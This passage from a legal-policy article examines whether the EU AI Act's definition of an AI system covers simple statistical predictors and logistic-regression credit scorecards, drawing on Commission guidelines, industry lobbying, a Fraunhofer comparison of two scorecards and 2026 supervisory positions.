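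The conflict could affect makers of medical software. In paragraph 39 the Commission calls early expert systems for diagnosis a prominent example of AI. In paragraph 55 it mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" that can't cope with the complexity a self-driving car faces, but it doesn't explain which systems it means. If a company's diagnostic tool runs on rules written by doctors, both the company and the authority that inspects it can find support for classing the tool as AI or as non-AI.

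### Exclusion by performance

The Commission's fourth group, in paragraph 49, excludes all systems "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if they technically use machine learning. The examples are a program that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average and one that estimates how many items a shop will sell each day. The shopkeeper's spreadsheet, which counted as AI under the 2021 draft, is therefore excluded.

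The Commission is right that such programs technically learn. Suppose a shop sold y₁, y₂, …, yₙ items on n past days, and someone wants the single number c that would have forecast those sales with the smallest total squared error:

E(c) = (y₁ − c)² + (y₂ − c)² + … + (yₙ − c)²

The error is smallest when its slope, −2[(y₁ − c) + … + (yₙ − c)], equals zero, which happens when c is the average of the past sales. Linear regression with no input factors therefore predicts the average. Adding the day of the week, then the weather, then a hundred other factors gradually turns the program into something everyone calls machine learning. There is no natural place to draw the line based on technique, which probably explains why the Commission tried to draw it based on performance.

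But Article 3(1) never mentions performance, and taken literally the test has perverse results. Suppose the benefits office buys a neural network to predict fraud, and it does no better than assuming that every claim carries the average risk. A basic rule could perform as well, so the network would fall outside the definition, and claimants would lose the Act's protection because the network predicts fraud poorly. A system's status could also change after release as its accuracy declined. Villalobos-Quesada adds that the Commission sets no threshold and doesn't say how to measure performance.

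ICCL objected on 7 February 2025, the day after the Commission approved the draft. It treats the performance test as an excuse for leaving out techniques that the Commission itself recognises as machine learning. It objects equally to paragraph 42, where the Commission suggests that many years of established use may show that a system does only basic data processing. Both passages remain in the final version of July 2025.

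The Commission's general defence is that AI systems vary too much for an exhaustive list, and that nobody should apply the definition mechanically because each system's architecture and functions need their own assessment. This is a fair answer to those who wanted a complete list, and it fits a recital meant to keep the definition flexible. But it doesn't justify paragraph 49, which is itself a mechanical rule about "all machine-based systems" of a certain kind. Regulators could read paragraph 49 more narrowly, since the heading is about "simple prediction systems" and most of the examples are crude baselines. It would then cover only programs that are themselves simple rules, however well or badly they perform. Regulators would do well to adopt this reading, though it would mean judging a system's simplicity rather than its performance.

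### Other ways to draw the line

Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor in Vienna, and the AI researcher Bernhard Nessler proposed a test based on degrees. The European Law Institute's *ELI Webinar on the Definition and Regulation of AI Systems* (2025) lists its three factors:

- how much data or specialist knowledge went into a system's development
- how far the system creates know-how while it operates
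- how far its outputs are formally indeterminate

They worried that the Commission's approach could sweep in spelling and grammar checkers.

Their first factor handles expert systems better than the building-phase reading does, because it treats knowledge from specialists and from data as equivalent. It would also give a reason to distinguish a large diagnostic system from a chess program with a simple scoring rule. Under the second, learning during use counts but isn't required. The third presumably concerns whether a task has one formally correct answer, as a sum does but a translation doesn't. But a test of degree needs a cut-off, and Article 3(1) doesn't supply one. The article doesn't mention these factors either, so the objection to the performance test also applies here, though less strongly, because Recital 12 mentions data and encoded knowledge.

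Villalobos-Quesada proposes a less ambitious questionnaire in which a provider answers yes or no for each of the seven elements and gives reasons for each answer. For autonomy and inference, the provider answers separately for development and use. This won't settle a borderline case, as SPIDeRR shows, but it would give a regulator a written argument to examine. She reports that uncertainty already leads people to treat simple statistical systems as AI to be safe, and warns that authorities in different countries could reach different answers about the same product.

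### What the Court of Justice might decide

A ruling from the Court of Justice would end some of this uncertainty, but the known requests from Bulgaria are poorly suited to producing one. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) lists all 17 questions in the first request, which concerns a dispute over phone bills. Four of them mention "Article 3(1)", each time referring to a consumer protection directive rather than the AI Act. In May 2026 Smith described the case as still undecided. The same Bulgarian court had also sent a second request in the dispute. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Order of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 18 December 2025* (2026) rejected it as manifestly inadmissible because the Bulgarian court had not given enough information about why it needed an answer.

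The insurers' case, C-245/25, comes closer. According to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026), the expert's software simulates a road accident from data that he enters. The judge asks about a high-risk AI system, and the software can be one only if it is an AI system. If programmers built the simulation from textbook mechanics, it would have autonomy on the Commission's reading but would probably run on rules defined solely by people. The Court could then explain what "infers" adds. It could also avoid the issue by finding that the software falls outside Annex III. The relevant entry covers systems that courts use, or that others use on their behalf, to interpret facts and law, and EU Law Radar, which lists the case as pending, thinks that a literal reading excludes an expert's calculation software.

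## Is a credit score built with logistic regression an AI system?

Annex III names credit scoring as a high-risk use, but many lenders calculate scores with logistic regression, which the guidelines may exclude from the definition. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a law firm's blog post, points out that if regression falls outside the definition, the Act would not apply at all to many credit and insurance systems that would otherwise be high-risk.

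### What the computer learns and what people decide

A credit score built with logistic regression uses the same formula as the toy spam filter, but the factors are facts about an applicant, such as her income or number of late payments, and the result is the probability that she will default. People fix the form of the equation in advance. The computer then uses records of past loans to calculate the weights that would have made the actual defaults and repayments most likely.

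Lenders and their critics agree on how the score is built but disagree on whether people defined its rule "solely" by themselves, as the exclusion in Recital 12 requires. Lenders stress that people chose the equation and can read every weight in it. Critics reply that nobody chose the weights, so people did not define the rule alone.

### The campaign over regression

The final text of the AI Act does not include the Council's 2022 recital that named logistic regression as a form of learning. In January 2024, while the technical details were still open, seven European associations of banks, credit bureaus, fintechs and leasing companies tried to have the opposite written into the recitals.

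*Understanding Credit Scoring*, a joint statement by the EBF and other associations, calls traditional scoring rule-based and transparent, and says it lacks the continuous learning of "true" AI. The associations wanted this description to cover decision trees as well as regression. One of Parliament's draft recitals said that simpler techniques may need regulating, "in particular" when combined with machine learning. The associations proposed adding regression to the recital's list of techniques and changing "in particular" to "only". Recital 12 of the final Act contains neither version.

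The Commission disagreed with the banks at first. It had told member states' representatives that it considered such techniques to be AI, according to Bertuzzi (2024), in *Inside the financial sector's uphill battle to escape the EU's AI Act*, written for the news service MLex. Two months later a dispute between Commission departments over logistic regression held up the guidelines, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system*. The Commission published them the next day, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, summarised them as excluding logistic regression, as the banks had asked.

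Leaseurope, one of the seven associations, later wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the industry had helped to move the Commission towards a narrower interpretation. It also admitted that the treatment of long-established statistical models was still open to interpretation.

### Two readings of paragraph 42

In paragraph 42 of its guidelines, the European Commission excludes systems whose job is to make mathematical optimisation work better. It also excludes those that speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". Read literally, this excludes systems that speed up or approximate a regression, but not regression itself. However, the Commission then explains that "those models" can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, and "those models" seems to refer to the regressions.

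Banks and insurers read the paragraph as excluding regression itself. The German Insurance Association (GDV) welcomed it as an express clarification in its *Positionspapier zur Definition eines KI-Systems nach Art. 3 Ziffer 1 KI-VO*. The EU's insurance supervisor, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), seems to have understood it the same way. According to the European actuaries' association (AAE, 2025), EIOPA cited the guidelines in its opinion on AI governance as leaving linear and logistic regression outside the definition.

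ICCL reads the paragraph the opposite way. It argues that the exclusion covers only what the heading describes, "Systems for improving mathematical optimization", and that the Act still applies to regression used for anything else. It cites paragraph 45, where the Commission contrasts improving a system's computational performance with adjusting its "decision making models in an intelligent way". ICCL argues that using regression to decide who gets public benefits involves that kind of adjustment.

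The argument from paragraph 45 is a little stretched, because the Commission is discussing systems that adjust themselves automatically, and an ordinary scorecard doesn't. But the Commission's examples, a weather simulation and a satellite network, support ICCL because neither resembles a credit score. Lenders also don't use scorecards to make another calculation faster. Fitting a regression does involve optimisation, since the computer minimises an error, but so does training a neural network.

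The history supports the banks' reading. Commission officials had just been arguing about whether the Act should cover logistic regression for credit scoring, so it would be odd for the exclusions to name the method only in order to address faster optimisation. The wording may be a compromise that let both sides in the Commission believe they had won, though nothing public confirms this.

The banks' reading also makes paragraph 42 hard to reconcile with the law. The paragraph describes models that infer but remain basic data processing, which Recital 12 seems to rule out. A regression also doesn't fit the Commission's own definition of basic data processing in paragraph 46, because that definition covers systems that work without any "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage of their life, and a regression learns its weights from past loans.

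The Commission's appeal to many years of established use is also hard to defend as a test of inference. Expert systems for medical diagnosis are old too, and the Commission counts them as AI. It is unclear whether the method or the individual system has to be old. A scorecard that a bank builds in 2028 is a new system, even if it uses a long-established method.

Supervisors have had decades to find out how regressions go wrong, so long use is relevant to risk. That is a reason for lighter duties, but it doesn't affect whether the system infers. A long-use test also isn't needed to protect existing scorecards, because the Act already exempts them unless their design changes significantly.

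A court that started from Article 3(1) and Recital 12 would therefore probably treat a regression fitted to past loans as an AI system. A bank could still reasonably argue to a regulator, citing paragraph 42, that it is not one.

### Two scorecards from the same data

Logistic regressions are not all of one kind, though much of the dispute assumes they are. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, by Poretschkin and Naeven (2026) of the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems in Germany, shows why they differ. It grades learning systems by how much of their structure comes from data.

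| Level | What the data determine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | A rule that officials wrote |
| 1 | The numbers in an equation of fixed form | Logistic regression on factors that people chose |
| 2 | Which of several predefined structures to use | Regression where an algorithm picks the factors |
| 3a | The structure itself, in a readable form | A decision tree |
| 3b | The structure itself, through similarities between cases | Judging an applicant by the most similar past borrowers |
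| 4 | The features that describe each case | A neural network |

The paper places level 0 outside the definition and levels 3 and 4 inside it. Whether the definition covers levels 1 and 2 is unclear. If paragraph 42 excludes regression, level 1 may fall outside, but one could equally say that any model fitted to data is "derived" from that data, which could put level 1 inside.

The researchers then built two scorecards from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers, using 70% of the records for training and the rest for testing. Both had to predict who would fall more than 90 days behind on a payment. The researchers left out age and number of dependants for ethical reasons. They sorted each remaining factor into groups, such as income bands, and gave each group a number called its weight of evidence:

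WoE = ln(share of all repayers in the group / share of all defaulters in the group)

For example, about 20.0% of repayers in the training data had no income on record, against 16.2% of defaulters. The weight of evidence for having no income on record is therefore ln(20.0/16.2), or about 0.21, which counts slightly in the applicant's favour. Both scorecards used these weight-of-evidence values as inputs to a logistic regression.

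The two scorecards differed in the steps before the regression. For the semi-automated scorecard, a decision tree chose the boundaries between groups. An algorithm then added factors one at a time, picking whichever improved the predictions most, until the gain became too small. For the manual scorecard, the researchers studied tables of default rates, set the boundaries by hand and kept the factors that separated repayers from defaulters well enough. The researchers rate a whole system by its most data-driven component, so the semi-automated scorecard reaches level 3a and the manual one only level 1.

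The semi-automated and manual scorecards predict default almost equally well. One measure, AUROC, is the chance that a scorecard ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The semi-automated scorecard scored 0.8517 and the manual one 0.8502.

The other measure, average precision, is more demanding when defaults are rare. To calculate it, a lender goes down the list of applicants, starting with the riskiest. At each defaulter, it notes what share of the people so far have defaulted, and at the end it averages those shares. Guessing would give roughly the overall default rate, just under 0.07 here. The semi-automated scorecard scored 0.3737, slightly higher than the manual one's 0.3602.

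The choice of method might make little difference to a borrower. One invented applicant, for example, earns 4,500 a month, uses a quarter of her credit limits and has once paid 30 to 59 days late. Her points come from the researchers' scorecards.

| Factor | Applicant | Semi-automated | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments 90 or more days late | None | 6 | 6 |
| Payments 60–89 days late | None | 3 | 3 |
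| Payments 30–59 days late | One | −13 | −14 |
| Share of credit limits used | 25% | 13 | 16 |
| Monthly income | 4,500 | −3 | −2 |
| Debt payments and living costs as a share of income | 30% | 4 | Not used |
| Property loans | One | Not used | 3 |
| **Total** | | **10** | **12** |

The researchers scaled the score so that every 20 extra points double the odds of repayment. Doubling the odds adds ln 2 to their logarithm, so each unit of log-odds equals 20/ln 2, or about 28.9 points. Her late payment has a weight of evidence of −0.882, which the semi-automated regression multiplies by a weight of about 0.51. Her points for that factor are therefore 28.9 × 0.51 × (−0.882), or about −13, as the table shows. With no late payment she would have had 8 points instead, and the 21-point difference would have slightly more than doubled her odds of repayment.

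The two totals differ by only 2 points, which changes her odds by about 7%. If zero points means odds of 14 to 1, roughly the ratio of repayers to defaulters in the data, her risk of default is about 4.8% on the first scorecard and 4.5% on the second. Yet if the legal boundary falls between levels 1 and 3, only the first lender needs risk management, logs and human oversight for its scorecard.

Poretschkin and Naeven conclude that regulators must look at the whole process of building a score, because anyone examining only the final equation would take both scorecards for plain regression. This is persuasive, but their levels are less firm than they appear in the table. They concede that tree-based grouping may drop to level 2 if the tree can make only a few splits at points fixed in advance. With 99 possible points, there are 99 ways to place one split but more than 71 million ways to place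 five, and there is no obvious number of splits at which choosing a grouping becomes constructing one.

Human intervention can also lower a scorecard's level. If an analyst merges two of the tree's income bands, the scorecard stays at level 3a, but if she replaces the tree's boundaries with her own, the researchers say the capability to infer is lost. But for all three late-payment factors, the tree and the humans arrived at the same groups, and the humans had also consulted default rates from the same data. A lender could therefore run the tree, study the result and have an employee type in rounder numbers. It would be strange if that took the scorecard out of the Act.

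### The dispute returns in 2026

By spring 2026 the German financial industry feared that the Commission was changing its mind. In the German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026), dated 23 April, banks and insurers wrote that there were indications the Commission's AI Office might extend the definition to common statistical methods, and that some national supervisors were having difficulty interpreting it. *KI-Verordnung* (2026), an insurance industry email of 5 May in the German parliament's lobby register, says the Commission intends to classify linear and logistic regression as AI. The sender, whose name is redacted, adds that an attempt to settle the matter in the Digital Omnibus negotiations had failed.

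Both documents come from lobbyists trying to prevent such a change, so they are weak evidence of what the Commission had decided. The change would not be surprising, because it would return the Commission to the view it gave member states in 2024.

The German Banking Industry Committee proposed that a system should count as AI only if adaptive, data-driven or not fully traceable mechanisms materially influence its "decision-shaping logic". This test would exclude a stand-alone regression, but it might cover a regression at the end of a longer process if other components generate its factors or retrain it regularly. Like the Fraunhofer researchers, the committee thus accepts that the system has to be assessed as a whole.

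But the test may cover more than intended. It treats setting the weighting of variables "dynamically or data-drivenly" as a sign of decision-shaping logic, and every fitted regression gets its weights from data. The phrase presumably refers to changes while the system is in use, but that reading would bring back adaptiveness as a requirement. The semi-automated scorecard is a harder case because an algorithm selected its factors. A bank could answer that the algorithm followed fixed, predefined rules, but so does the training of a neural network. The paper also lists classical expert systems as non-AI, which contradicts Recital 12 and the Commission's examples.

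In an opinion of 13 March, the European Central Bank (2026) asked lawmakers for a more limited exclusion. It wanted generalised linear models, the family that includes linear and logistic regression, excluded from the high-risk category when lenders use them for credit scoring. It argued that a small, stable set of parameters fully explains how these models work, and that banking supervisors already examine them closely. The exclusion would not cover regressions inside more complex AI systems.

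EIOPA made a similar request for insurers. In April it asked for clarity about both AI systems in general and high-risk ones, according to MLex's *Insurers seek to exclude their risk-assessment models from EU's AI Act* (2026). It sent a second letter on 10 July, whose title, as given in EIOPA's *Letter and technical annex on the exclusion of GLMs and GAMs* (2026), refers only to the high-risk classification. These requests suggest that not everyone agrees that paragraph 42 already excludes these models. DAV (2026), the German actuaries' association, said in June that the guidelines leave considerable room for interpretation on this point.

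The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, leaves the question open. It repeats that a system must first meet the definition of an AI system, and refers readers to the 2025 guidelines. The chapter on credit assumes that the system is AI. Its first example of a high-risk system turns payment behaviour and income into a number that supports a decision on a consumer loan or mortgage. Both Fraunhofer scorecards would fit that description, if they are AI systems.

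The rest of the chapter limits the high-risk category according to use. The European Commission excludes software that only values collateral, sets prices or assesses companies, as well as credit for leisure or travel. Having a loan officer make the final decision doesn't by itself exempt a score. The Commission also wants regulators to assess linked AI systems as a whole, so that nobody can avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts. This resembles the Fraunhofer approach, but it applies to components that already count as AI.

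DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) calls the chapter useful but says that financial firms often struggle with the step before it, deciding which of their systems are AI at all. The high-risk guidelines were still a draft on 30 July, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

Whether the Commission exempts regression through the definition or through the high-risk list matters in practice. Article 3(1) is the same for every use, so if a stand-alone regression isn't an AI system at a bank, it isn't one at the benefits office either. The banks' argument that supervisors already inspect their models doesn't apply to a regression that refuses someone's benefit claim. The European Central Bank's proposal to change the high-risk category would relieve the bank of its duties but not the benefits office.
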